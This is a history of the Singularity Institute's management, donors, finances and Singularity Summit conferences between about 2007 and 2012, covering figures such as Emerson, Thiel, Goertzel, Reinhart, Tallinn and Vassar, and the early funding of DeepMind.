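The institute grew fastest in 2007. It announced a $400,000 matching challenge, four times the limit of the previous one, along with several new staff and a board seat for Kurzweil, as Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reported. Three donors, including Thiel, gave a total of $323,000 that year. The institute also started a blog in May to cover its research and outreach, according to KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007), and added a series of interviews and an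 introductory video. It began a summer intern program in 2008.

Emerson had help raising the money. Vassar, then a supporter with a business career in New York, later wrote that he had played "a major role in arranging matching funds" for the 2007 challenge. Because of the expansion, the institute spent more than it received in 2008, the only such year between 2002 and 2009, and apparently covered the difference with savings from 2007.

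Kurzweil's directorship probably did more for the institute's publicity than for its governance. He seems to have attended at most one board meeting, and because of a misunderstanding with Emerson, he may not have known for much of the period that he was on the board.

### Ben Goertzel and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, who had criticized the Extropians in 2000, became the institute's director of research in 2007. He ran a software company called Novamente and was one of the best-known advocates of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the full range of problems people can. The speaker list in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* already gives him the title. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, he was responsible for "overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division".

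Goertzel's own account is much more modest. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he wrote that he took the title while the institute was helping to fund his project OpenCog, and that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". Other people directed the rest, which suited him. He and his colleagues sometimes discussed working in a more unified way but never did, which he thought quite normal for a small start-up. He seems to have drawn no salary from the institute.

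OpenCog was an attempt to build AGI with code that anyone could use and improve. Its first support came in 2008, when the institute made a grant and Novamente gave software it had developed between 2001 and 2007. According to Timelines, 11 interns worked on the project that summer with money from Google's Summer of Code, a program that pays students to write open-source software.

Funding OpenCog was an odd choice for the institute, which had promised in 2004 not to start a dangerous AI project before proving that the result would be good. Goertzel doubted that anyone could ever produce such a proof. He rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he did not think anyone had shown this to be likely. He proposed building early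 systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and developing a theory of machine ethics by studying how they behaved.

The grant is understandable because OpenCog was at such an early stage that nobody had to consider it dangerous, and because the project fitted the broader purpose the institute had adopted in 2007. Having a director of research with a doctorate may also have seemed a good answer to people who objected that Yudkowsky had no degree. Emerson appears to have been the project's main supporter at the institute. A founder with firm views on how to build a safe machine would have been less likely to approve the grant, so it is perhaps the clearest case of a different manager changing what the institute did.

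### The handover

Emerson left in early 2009. On February 16, Vassar introduced himself as president in a letter on the institute's blog, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), and said he had been taking over the management for the previous few weeks. The letter mentions Emerson only once, where Vassar directs volunteers, donors and would-be researchers to himself instead of to Emerson. Vassar gave no reason for the change and did not review Emerson's work.

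Vassar kept much of the institute's existing work. He counted the Singularity Summit among the successes he meant to build on. Anissimov was on the staff that year as media director. Vassar also planned to finish a software tool for combining forecasts about future technology, which staff and associates had begun in 2008. He wanted more research than before, both inside the institute and through grants to outside scholars.

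Vassar's letter leaves out OpenCog, and Goertzel wrote that the institute's relationship with the project "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed over to Vassar. Goertzel was still using his title at the October 2009 conference but gave it up in 2010, since the institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus and he was directing no research there. He stayed on as an adviser and described the institute as having been "quite good to me, overall". He still credited its support with getting OpenCog started.

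### Why so little has been written about him

Timelines credits Emerson's tenure with the start of the Summit, the move to California and Thiel's support. Its list of things still to find out includes "who is Tyler Emerson?"

The 2005 *Yudkowsky* entry names him in its third paragraph and later describes his hiring and his earlier work with Smart. By 2011, the corresponding passage of the *Singularity Institute* entry went straight from talks at two conferences in 2003 to the *I, Robot* campaign of 2004. The editors had cut the appointments of the two people hired just before the campaign.

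This is partly because Emerson wrote bulletins and emails, which few people reread, while Yudkowsky wrote essays that new readers were still finding years later. When someone gave Emerson public credit, he passed some of it on to Yudkowsky. The timing of Emerson's departure probably mattered too. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, the month of Vassar's letter, and much of the later argument about the institute took place there, among people who had often arrived after Emerson left.

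Neither Vassar's letter nor Goertzel's account mentions a quarrel between Emerson and Yudkowsky or the board. The dates would fit a falling-out over OpenCog or the 2008 deficit, but they would fit equally well if Emerson had had enough after five years, or if Vassar had been willing to take the job and the board preferred him.

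## Peter Thiel and the other large donors

Peter Thiel began funding the Singularity Institute in December 2005, three years after eBay bought PayPal, the online payments company he had co-founded. He was probably the institute's largest donor for the rest of the decade, although at least one other person gave almost as much in 2007. He later came to think the institute had turned against the technology he had wanted to advance.

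### Thiel's gifts

Thiel's first known gift came through the $100,000 matching challenge that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, the month he joined the advisory board. A $400,000 challenge followed in May 2007 to fund a long-term research program to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems". Emerson sent the news to Boing Boing, whose post *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* named Thiel as the backer.

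In late 2010 Thiel invited about 200 wealthy acquaintances to an event in San Francisco, where the institute and seven other groups each spoke for about five minutes. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, his foundation would match gifts made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each group. If every guest had given the full amount, the institute would have received about $400,000, half of it from Thiel, but the actual sum was presumably much smaller.

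The best evidence of how much the institute depended on Thiel comes from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed some of its staff. They told him that the institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, and that it spent about $500,000 a year. By those figures, Thiel supplied 36 to 50 percent of its income, enough to cover about half of its spending.

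The staff's figure was an estimate and may have been low. Measured against the roughly $915,000 in the institute's tax data for 2010, Thiel's share would fall to about 27 percent, which is still a lot for one donor. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and the tax figure includes conference income.

The usual figure for Thiel's total giving is over $1.6 million. The dated gifts are up to $100,000 from the first challenge, $125,000 in 2007 and $250,000 in the year before February 2011. Together they come to at most $475,000, less than a third of the total. If that total is right, Thiel gave more than $1.1 million at other times, either in 2008 and 2009 or after the interview.

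These were small gifts by Thiel's standards. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching money to the Methuselah Foundation for research on aging, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. Parloff (2014) reported in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you* that the Thiel Foundation was by then giving away $13 million to $15 million a year. A quarter of a million dollars would have been less than 2 percent of that.

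### The other donors

Robert Zahra gave $123,000 in 2007, $2,000 less than the $125,000 on record for Thiel. Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Both have received far less attention than Thiel, probably because neither was famous for anything else.

Edwin Evans, the main donor in the spring of 2004, began giving before any of them. He ran a startup that made mobile applications, and he was still donating seven years later.

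Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had co-founded the internet telephone service Skype, was a newer supporter. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor. Tallinn wrote that machines would take over from humans in steering history this century, and that there would be only one chance to get the change right.

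The backers of the matching challenges changed a good deal in five years.

| Challenge | Amount announced | Named backers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Thiel |
| From May 2007 | $400,000 | Thiel |
| Winter 2010 to 2011 | $125,000 | Tallinn and Evans |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | Nineteen, including Zahra, Cartmell and Evans |

The nineteen backers of summer 2011 put up an average of about $6,600 each. They included Luke Nosek, who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, and several people known mainly as LessWrong writers. Thiel was not among them. The institute could now run a challenge of reasonable size without relying on one very rich person.

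Donors whose gifts the backers matched often gave a lot relative to what they had. One donor in the winter challenge gave $5,100, which he said was all the money in his bank account, and promised to find more before the challenge closed. Another gave $512 on top of a monthly donation. A third gave $1,047, which an employer also matched.

Some supporters doubted that matching made any difference. During the summer challenge, one asked what the backers would do with their money if small donors didn't contribute, and added that unless the backers had signed something, they could give it to the institute anyway. Someone who seems to have been one of the backers replied, half joking, that he had set aside $1,100. He said that if the challenge reached only 80 percent of its goal, he would give 80 percent of his money and spend the rest on a party.

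The doubt applies to Thiel's challenges too. If he would have given $100,000 in the winter of 2005 to 2006 regardless of what others gave, a $500 donation added only $500 to the institute's funds, not $1,000. No known statement by Thiel shows whether he would have.

Large donors also gained a formal say in the institute. According to a 2011 comment on LessWrong, the board consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors. The comment did not name the donors, but Evans was probably one of them. Thiel held only an advisory post, so he could not vote on the budget or the choice of manager, although donors who had given less could.

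### Brandon Reinhart's study of the tax returns

Most of what is known about the donors of this period comes from Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who researched the institute while deciding whether to donate. He had no ties to it and had never given it money. Before starting his research, he pledged enough to send one person to its short rationality training camp.

Reinhart downloaded the eight returns for 2002 to 2009, copied their figures into a spreadsheet and checked whether each year's closing balance matched the next year's opening balance. He posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), on April 25 and asked readers to look for mistakes. Yudkowsky found one almost at once. Reinhart had counted part of Yudkowsky's 2009 pay twice, because the return listed it both as salary and under the cost of a program. The corrected salary of $95,550 was still too high for the year because, Yudkowsky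 explained, the payroll company had included his pay for January 2010.

In the finished version, *SIAI*, Reinhart reported that donations had grown steadily and had risen more sharply from 2006, when large donors began to give. In 2007, Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell gave most of the money donated to the institute. Its total receipts reached $631,794 in 2009, a figure its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, gave Karnofsky after the interview.

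Reinhart had expected the institute to live on small gifts from enthusiasts, and he wrote that he "must have been out to lunch" when he made that prediction. The draft warned that the institute would have to cut services if it lost any major donor, and that it could not have offered its existing services without Thiel's early support. The institute's savings would not have covered a full year of spending.

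Besides the $70,179 mismatch between the 2005 and 2006 returns, he found an error of less than five dollars in the 2004 balance and noted a theft that the institute reported in 2009.

The study is more reliable on the institute's totals than on its donors. Reinhart had to assemble the list of large gifts from three sources: the 2009 return for several earlier years, the institute's public list of donors for 2010, and a conversation with the institute for Thiel's 2006 gift. He left out known gifts below $5,000, so the list doesn't show how many small donors there were or how much they gave in total. He also finished the study as a supporter who intended to donate, but he said so, and anyone could check his figures against the returns.

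### Why a charity with rich donors needs small ones

US tax law gave the institute a reason to want small gifts even when it had enough large ones. A charity that relies on a few donors rather than the public may become a private foundation, which has to follow stricter rules and whose donors can usually deduct less.

To show that it has enough public support, a charity like the institute calculates the public share of its support over several years (four in the institute's explanation to donors, five under current rules). It qualifies automatically if that share is at least a third. If the share is lower but at least a tenth, it can still qualify by showing that it is set up to attract money from the public. Each person's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Anything above that still counts toward the total, so a very large gift can lower the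 public share.

Suppose a charity receives $1 million over the period. One patron gives $600,000, three others give $100,000 each, and a thousand people give $100 each. Two percent of the total is $20,000, so the four large donors count for $80,000. The small gifts count in full and add $100,000. Public support is therefore $180,000, or 18 percent, and the charity can still qualify.

The charity can accept the large donations only because of the thousand small donors, who give a tenth of its money. Without them, the total falls to $900,000 and the limit for each donor to $18,000. The four large donors then count for $72,000, which is 8 percent, and the charity fails the test.

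By the same arithmetic, a charity with just one patron needs small gifts to supply about 31.3 percent of the total to reach a third, since the patron's allowance supplies the other 2 percent. Each dollar in small gifts allows about $2.19 from the patron. At the 10 percent minimum, each dollar allows $11.50.

A matching challenge fits this rule well. If one patron matches small gifts dollar for dollar, half the money counts as public support, and the patron's allowance brings the share to 52 percent. The institute told its donors that small gifts let it accept more from its major supporters, and once warned them that it was running short of public support. A $100 gift therefore helped the institute more than its size suggests, even in a year when Thiel gave $100,000.

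### The $400,000 challenge and the $125,000 gift

The institute announced a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel, but the tax filings show only $125,000 from him for 2007. The public support rule is relevant to this discrepancy.

The announced figure may have included both sides of the match. In the summer of 2011, $125,000 in matching money was supposed to raise a total of $250,000. If the institute counted the same way in 2007, the backers would have owed at most $200,000. Thiel and Cartmell together gave exactly that amount, but this could be a coincidence. If their gifts made up the whole match, Zahra's $123,000 was not part of it. Vassar's later statement that he had helped arrange the matching funds also suggests that there was more than one backer.

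Thiel would have owed only as much as other people gave. He may have paid part of his share in 2008 or through a gift that the later return did not list.

Alternatively, the $125,000 may be only part of the gift. In *SIAI Fundraising*, Reinhart described the amounts in the 2009 return as "excess donations", which could mean only the part above the 2 percent limit. But even if the institute had taken in as much every year as it did in 2009, 2 percent of four years' support would be about $50,000. Adding that would bring Thiel's gift to about $175,000, still less than half of the announced sum.

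The surviving evidence is not enough to reconcile the two figures. Thiel publicly backed the challenge and gave at least $125,000 that year. The $400,000 was the size of the appeal and does not establish how much he gave.

### What Thiel thought he was funding

Thiel said little in public at the time about why he supported the institute in particular. Emerson reported in 2006 that its vision and Yudkowsky's work had impressed Thiel. Xconomy reported that he spoke about all eight groups together at the 2010 event. He contrasted technologies that copy what already works with "intensive" ones that try to make the best things in the world dramatically better. He admitted that the groups' plans might sound "really weird and really strange", but thought anything completely new would.

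He also worried about catastrophe. In a 2007 essay he wrote of a possible "secular apocalypse", which Parloff explains as human extinction through nuclear war, disease, climate change or a similar disaster. That worry would have given him a reason to support research on safe AI.

Thiel gave his fullest account of the institute much later, in a talk at the Oxford Union that a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). He recalled that in about 2003, people thought a machine as smart as a human would be dangerous and would take hard work to make friendly, but they were still hopeful. He said the institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". By 2015, when he had got back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and he said the project had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning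 Man camp". He thought it had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite", meaning from wanting to transform humanity through technology to wanting to stop technology.

He said an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky had finally confirmed this suspicion. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment and should aim to die "with slightly more dignity".

Thiel's memory fits part of the record. When he started giving, the institute still promised on its website to hasten the singularity, and it still meant to build the machine itself. But it had also ruled out starting without a proof of safety, and the 2007 appeal that carried his name was for money to make AI safe. He remembers the institute as a "little bit careful," which is much too weak a description, since its main project was on hold until it had a theory of safety.

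Thiel and the institute both changed after his first gifts. Yudkowsky grew more afraid of what AI would do, while Thiel, his former patron, came to worry more about technological stagnation. From about 2008 Thiel argued that technological progress outside computing had nearly stopped. By 2014, as he told Parloff, he feared that a world without major breakthroughs would become unstable and drift into a war that might destroy it. His foundation had a program for startups working on physical technology rather than software.

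Thiel's later statements are harsher about Yudkowsky but surprisingly sympathetic to the case for caution. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he said he disliked both the "luddites" and the effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and includes many people worried about AI. But he thought "this time around they are winning the arguments", according to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He added that he would probably want to become a Luddite too if the best story Silicon Valley could tell ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses.

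Two months later, in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), he repeated that the effective altruists were winning, although he was "not on the Luddite side". He considered autonomous weapons a serious danger. But he dismissed the idea that AI might become "a godlike intelligence" as "futuristic transhumanist nonsense", although the founders of the institute he had funded believed something very similar.

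He objected mainly to the remedy. He told the Hoover Institution that people who worry about such risks usually end up wanting a world government strong enough to stop dangerous technologies, and that a totalitarian world government would be as great a danger as any of those risks. In lectures in 2025 he put this in religious terms. He said the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who rules the world before its end, would in this century be someone who wanted to stop all science. Reason (2025) quotes him as naming Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of "the legionnaires of the Antichrist". When Thiel first gave the institute money, Yudkowsky was its research fellow and Bostrom was one of its advisers. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel says such people do not knowingly serve anything sinister.

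Thiel has not become an AI enthusiast either. In The Spectator's *'I've been allergic to AI for a long time'* (2025), he worried that a few large companies might capture most of the returns and that AI would replace more labor than it helped. He still thought that, with no other source of growth, we would be "out of our minds not to take it".

### What a patron can claim

Thiel could claim that he kept the institute going and helped it grow. He provided a large part of its income in at least two of the years for which figures exist, and in those years it did work that both its admirers and its critics consider important. Yudkowsky was on the payroll while he wrote most of the Sequences. Thiel's name was also useful. When Karnofsky said that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute's mission, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn in reply.

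Yudkowsky had been working full time on AI for more than five years, the first two with the Atkinses' support, when Thiel began to give. Thiel therefore did not start Yudkowsky's career, though Gizmodo suggested something like this after the 2025 lectures when it called him "at least partially" responsible for it. Thiel was not irreplaceable either. Without him the institute would probably have been smaller and poorer in 2007, but Zahra and Cartmell were also giving large sums, and by 2011 a much wider group of people could back a challenge.

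Thiel's disagreement with the institute makes it harder to say what he deserves credit for. Suppose Mei paid for an orchard trust's first lease because she hoped its old apples would revive the local cider trade. Ten years later, the trust campaigns against alcohol. Without the orchard she helped fund, the trust might have had no audience for its campaign. But it would be strange to praise her for the campaign, which she never wanted and had no vote on.

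Thiel is in much the same position. People who are glad that the institute drew attention to the dangers of AI have reason to be glad of his gifts, but not to credit him with foreseeing where they would lead. If he is right that the institute's influence has been harmful, he shares some responsibility for making it possible, though he could not have been expected to foresee it in 2005. The institute's board and staff made the decisions that changed its direction.

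Tallinn can claim more credit per dollar than Thiel. He looked for flaws in the argument that AI was dangerous, found none that convinced him, and funded the work because of that argument. Thiel's early gifts probably did more to keep the institute alive, but Tallinn chose the purpose it went on to pursue.

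## The Singularity Summit: who organized it and what came of it

The Singularity Summit, held every year from 2006 to 2012, became the institute's most visible activity. A university program, several sponsors and the institute's staff all worked on it, but later accounts mostly credit two or three famous people.

### Stanford, May 13, 2006

The first Summit was a free one-day event in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. A month beforehand, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the SL4 mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and warned that seats were apparently going fast. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers, hosted the event with six co-sponsors: the Singularity Institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the drug company United Therapeutics, the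 design studio MINE, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student club.

Kurzweil gave the keynote. The other speakers included Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the novelist Cory Doctorow, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had just won a $2 million race for robot cars. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who wanted to stop most of the technologies under discussion, took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image. Yudkowsky also spoke, and Thiel and Emerson moderated.

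The release listed three press contacts: Emerson, Stanford program associate director Todd Davies, and a publicist. People had to use a Stanford web page to get a seat, but the phone number for general questions was Emerson's, so he was handling inquiries about the whole event as well as the institute's part in it.

When Reason, the writer of Fight Aging!, called the institute the "principal driving force" behind the Summit, Emerson replied that this was only "partially accurate". He explained that it was a Stanford event, which the Symbolic Systems Program had organized and the institute had co-sponsored. But in the August 2007 press release for *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, he said that too few scientists understood the issues around advanced AI, "which is why I have created the summit".

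Both statements could be true. Stanford may have been formally responsible for an event that Emerson had thought of and largely put together. He had a reason to be tactful in 2006, since a university program would not want people to think it had merely lent its name. By 2007 the institute was organizing the conference without Stanford and needed to sell tickets, which gave him a reason to boast. It is unclear how much of the first year's work Davies and his colleagues did.

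### Who founded it

There are three common answers to the question of who started the Summit, and they differ mostly in the kind of contribution they count.

| Version | Who gets the credit | What it mainly counts |
|---|---|---|
| The popular version | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel | Ideas, fame and money |
| MIRI | The institute, Kurzweil and Thiel | Sponsorship |
| The 2006 announcements | The Symbolic Systems Program as host, with Davies and Emerson as contacts | Hosting and managing |

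The account on MIRI's page about the conference fits the list of sponsors well, since the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel each had an organization among the six co-sponsors in 2006. Reinhart gave almost the same account in *SIAI* and cited the Summit's own website, so this was probably the official history by 2011. It leaves out Stanford and credits Emerson only indirectly, through his work for the institute.

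The popular version differs from MIRI's only in naming Yudkowsky instead of the institute. It is a small example of a founder-centered account, since it credits him with his organization's work. The people known to have organized the first Summit were Emerson and the Stanford staff. Yudkowsky gave a talk and passed on the announcement, and his research had helped to attract Thiel, according to Emerson. He may also have helped to choose the speakers or persuade them to come.

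Kurzweil has a stronger claim to credit for the Summit than either comparison suggests. His best seller *The Singularity Is Near* came out the year before the first Summit, and he appears in all seven years of MIRI's list of talks and panels, compared with five for Yudkowsky and four for Thiel.

Thiel and Emerson moderated the Singularity Summit in 2006, Emerson chaired it in 2007 with Thiel as master of ceremonies, and Vassar introduced it in 2009. Thiel's fund was one of several sponsors in the first year, and from the second year the audience paid too. An entry in LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, goes further than the popular version and is inaccurate about both the host and the funding. In it, Yudkowsky "hosted an annual conference" that Thiel funded.

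### Hibbard's complaint

By choosing the speakers, the organizers also decided which opinions the audience would hear. Three days before the first Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that none of the speakers was going to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted somebody at the conference to make that case, though he did not try to prove in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that regulation was necessary.

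Hibbard went through the program speaker by speaker. He hoped that Bostrom would raise the subject, but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favor of regulating AI. Kurzweil supported rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that they could work for AI, because a greater intelligence would find a way around them. Yudkowsky, in Hibbard's view, was very clear about both the dangers of AI and "his contempt for any regulation". McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies, which Hibbard thought politically impossible and a shameful waste of their benefits.

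He thought the obvious speaker was James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He also suggested the Dalai Lama, as an ethical leader with an interest in science. Jeff Medina, another correspondent, advised him to send questions to the Summit instead, and he sent two.

The complaint was fair. Davies had promised "a range of thinkers" in the press release, and the program did include skeptics such as McKibben. But although it had people who wanted to build these machines and a person who wanted to prohibit them, it had nobody from the wide range of positions in between, where most governments would look for a policy. Hughes spoke at the 2007 Summit and joined Yudkowsky and Christine Peterson in a discussion with Kurzweil. Emerson may have invited Hughes because of Hibbard's message, or just because Hughes was a natural choice for a longer program.

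### From a free event to a small surplus

In 2007 the Summit grew to two days and moved to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. It was in San Jose in 2008 and then alternated between New York and San Francisco until 2012. The 2012 Summit was the last before the institute sold the conference. According to MIRI, the Summit usually drew more than 800 people and had about 25 speakers a year.

The Summit charged for tickets in 2007, so Reinhart was wrong to write that it was free until 2008. Emerson advertised tickets for the September 2007 event at $50, which bought a reserved seat on both days, two lunches and a reception. In Reinhart's own figures, the institute's income from the conference begins in 2007.

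The ticket price was deliberately low. Emerson wrote that tickets to such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he wanted a large audience. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, according to the tax return. Selling 800 tickets at full price would have raised $40,000, leaving about 60 percent of the cost to be covered by sponsors, donors or the institute's own funds.

Costs rose every year after that, and so did income from tickets and sponsors. In *SIAI*, Reinhart reported that the Summit first made a surplus in 2010, which was also said to be its largest year so far. He did not yet have the 2010 return, so he probably got this from the institute's staff, with whom he had discussed that year's finances. The staff had told Karnofsky (2011) in February that the Summit was "(slightly)" revenue-positive.

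Reinhart had expected the conference to lose money. He was pleasantly surprised, and hoped, optimistically, that it would become a dependable source of income. In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the institute asked donors to help "stage the upcoming Singularity Summit". This doesn't mean that the 2011 conference lost money, since an organizer has to pay for a hall before most of the tickets are sold. But a conference that roughly paid for itself was valuable mainly for its publicity and contacts.

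Time, Popular Science and the Guardian all ran articles about the summit, and Reinhart estimated that recordings of the talks had reached hundreds of thousands of people online. Vassar was often the public face of the event. He introduced the New York conference in October 2009, gave a talk in 2010, and in 2011 debated the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that innovation had slowed down. In Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, Vassar presented readers with two possible futures, one in which robots killed them and everyone they loved and another in which they lived forever.

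Anissimov, as media director, presumably publicized the Summit, which was the institute's biggest event. Amy Willey (later Amy Willey Labenz), the chief operating officer, earned about $50,000 a year. The first Summit of her tenure was also the first to make a surplus. She probably deserves a good part of the credit, since an operations manager normally handles a conference's contracts and budget, but it isn't clear how she, Vassar and Anissimov divided the work.

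### How DeepMind's founders met Thiel

The Summit's most important known consequence involves DeepMind, an AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the San Francisco Summit that August. Hassabis spoke about a new way to build AGI and hesitated before saying the term, according to an account on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers.

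Thiel became the company's first major investor. He put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million it raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article based largely on anonymous interviews. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, and the same article puts the early investors' return at 5,000 percent. At that rate, Thiel's £1.4 million became roughly £70 million, dozens of times the total he is said to have given the institute.

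The investment and the two talks are well established, but the stories of how the men met are mostly second-hand. The fullest is in *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of DeepMind whose publisher advertises unprecedented access to Hassabis. As a blogger retells it in *Book Review*, Legg already knew the people around the institute, brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel.

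In another version, the important meeting took place at a party in Thiel's home. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) repeats this story from The New York Times. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel liked the game, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but very different strengths. According to LittleSis, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference itself.

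These versions are compatible if the introduction took place at a party connected with the Summit. The party in the chess story may have been the reception held on Marina Boulevard at the start of the 2010 conference. Thiel is not on MIRI's list of speakers for that year, which makes a private meeting a little more likely than one in the conference hall. But the accounts of the place, the conversation and Yudkowsky's introduction all come from what people remembered years later.

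If Mallaby's story is right, several people deserve credit for different parts of it. Legg saw that the Summit was a good place to look for money, and the institute's staff gave him and Hassabis places on the program. Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel, which was a valuable favor but not the same as hosting the conference. Hassabis then had to persuade Thiel, who already had reasons to listen. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. According to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, he also liked that building AGI was such an unpopular bet, and he stopped investing in late 2012 partly because he thought DeepMind had become too mainstream.

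DeepMind might well have found money without the Summit. Legg knew people who knew Thiel, and Thiel was looking for ambitious technology companies. The conference probably made the meeting happen sooner, and a few months could have made a difference to a new company with an odd-sounding plan.

The institute had less clear reason to be pleased. By 2010 its purpose was to develop a theory of safe AI, and its conference had helped DeepMind, a company that wanted to build AGI, find its first large investor. The best argument that this was good for the institute comes from Tallinn, who invested in later rounds and joined DeepMind's board. He recalled that he and Luke Nosek, who represented Thiel's venture capital firm, had promoted safety there and that their concerns "did indeed resonate" with the team. Tallinn is describing his own influence, so he may have overestimated it.

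Tallinn's connection with DeepMind doesn't seem to have come from the Summit. He walked up to Hassabis after a talk at a conference in early 2011, and the nearest Summits were in August 2010 and October 2011.

### Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk titled "The future of life: a cosmic perspective" at the New York Summit in October 2011. In May 2014 he helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works to reduce large risks from technology. The institute brought AI researchers and critics together at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Summit may have contributed to these later events, but their timing alone does not establish that.

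The evidence that the Summit prompted Max Tegmark's work on humanity's long-term future is weak. His talk shows that he was thinking publicly about the subject by 2011, but he may have accepted the invitation because it already interested him. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* instead traces his work to a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about problems he wasn't trying to fix.

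The timing in that story is also doubtful. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, says Tegmark's resolution on January 1, 2015 led to the Puerto Rico conference, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, the conference began on January 2. An international meeting takes more than a day to arrange, so Tegmark must have made the resolution earlier or already been well into the work when he made it.

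Several other people helped start the Future of Life Institute. SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* names his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a Harvard student. Tallinn was one of the institute's five founding members, according to CSER, a Cambridge University research center he had also helped start.

Tallinn is the most plausible link between the Summit and the Future of Life Institute, since he and Tegmark were both on the 2011 program. They could have met at that Summit in New York, or earlier, or later, and appearing on the same program doesn't prove that they talked about founding anything. If they did meet there, whoever put together the program deserves some credit for the meeting. The evidence is far too weak to call the institute a result of the Summit.

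### New donors

Reinhart thought the Summit would help the institute's fundraising because it let supporters meet others who shared their concerns. This is reasonable, and a conference with 800 guests very likely brought in some small gifts, but it is much harder to name a large donor whom the Summit recruited.

Evans and Thiel were both donating to the institute before the first summit. The Stanford summit could have influenced Zahra and Cartmell, who made large gifts the following year, but nothing connects them with it. Nosek could easily have heard of the institute from Thiel.

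Tallinn has given the clearest account of how he became interested. He came across Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008 and thought they contained an important logical argument. In March 2009 he met Yudkowsky in a cafe beside a California highway. After talking for four hours, Tallinn was convinced that the argument was strong enough to take seriously. He first spoke at a Summit two and a half years later, so for this donor, at least, the credit belongs to Yudkowsky's writing and conversation rather than to the conference.

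GiveWell, the outside charity evaluator that looked most closely at the institute, also learned about it from sources other than the Summit. In a June 2010 post called "Singularity Summit", its writer said that everything he knew about the institute's cause came from two blogs, LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Vassar. When Karnofsky interviewed the staff eight months later, he treated speaking at the Summit as only a loose connection with the institute, not as an endorsement.

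## Michael Vassar's presidency, 2009 to 2012

Michael Vassar was president of the institute from February 2009 to January 2012. Its income rose in those years, and two people who arrived as interns later held its most important management posts. But it lost $118,803 to theft, and GiveWell looked at it twice and was not persuaded that it was a good place to donate.

### From supporter to president

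Vassar went to Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry, according to *Michael Vassar*, a biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a charity he advised. He worked in several laboratories, served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, took a business degree at Drexel University and worked for Aon, an insurance broker. He then founded SirGroovy.com, a music licensing company, in New York.

He had also written about technological risk, which Emerson is not known to have done. He and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas wrote an analysis of the dangers of advanced molecular manufacturing. In another paper, "Corporate Cornucopia", he argued that tiny factories able to build almost anything would be the largest commercial opportunity ever, but that their sudden arrival and military importance would make it hard for any company to profit from them.

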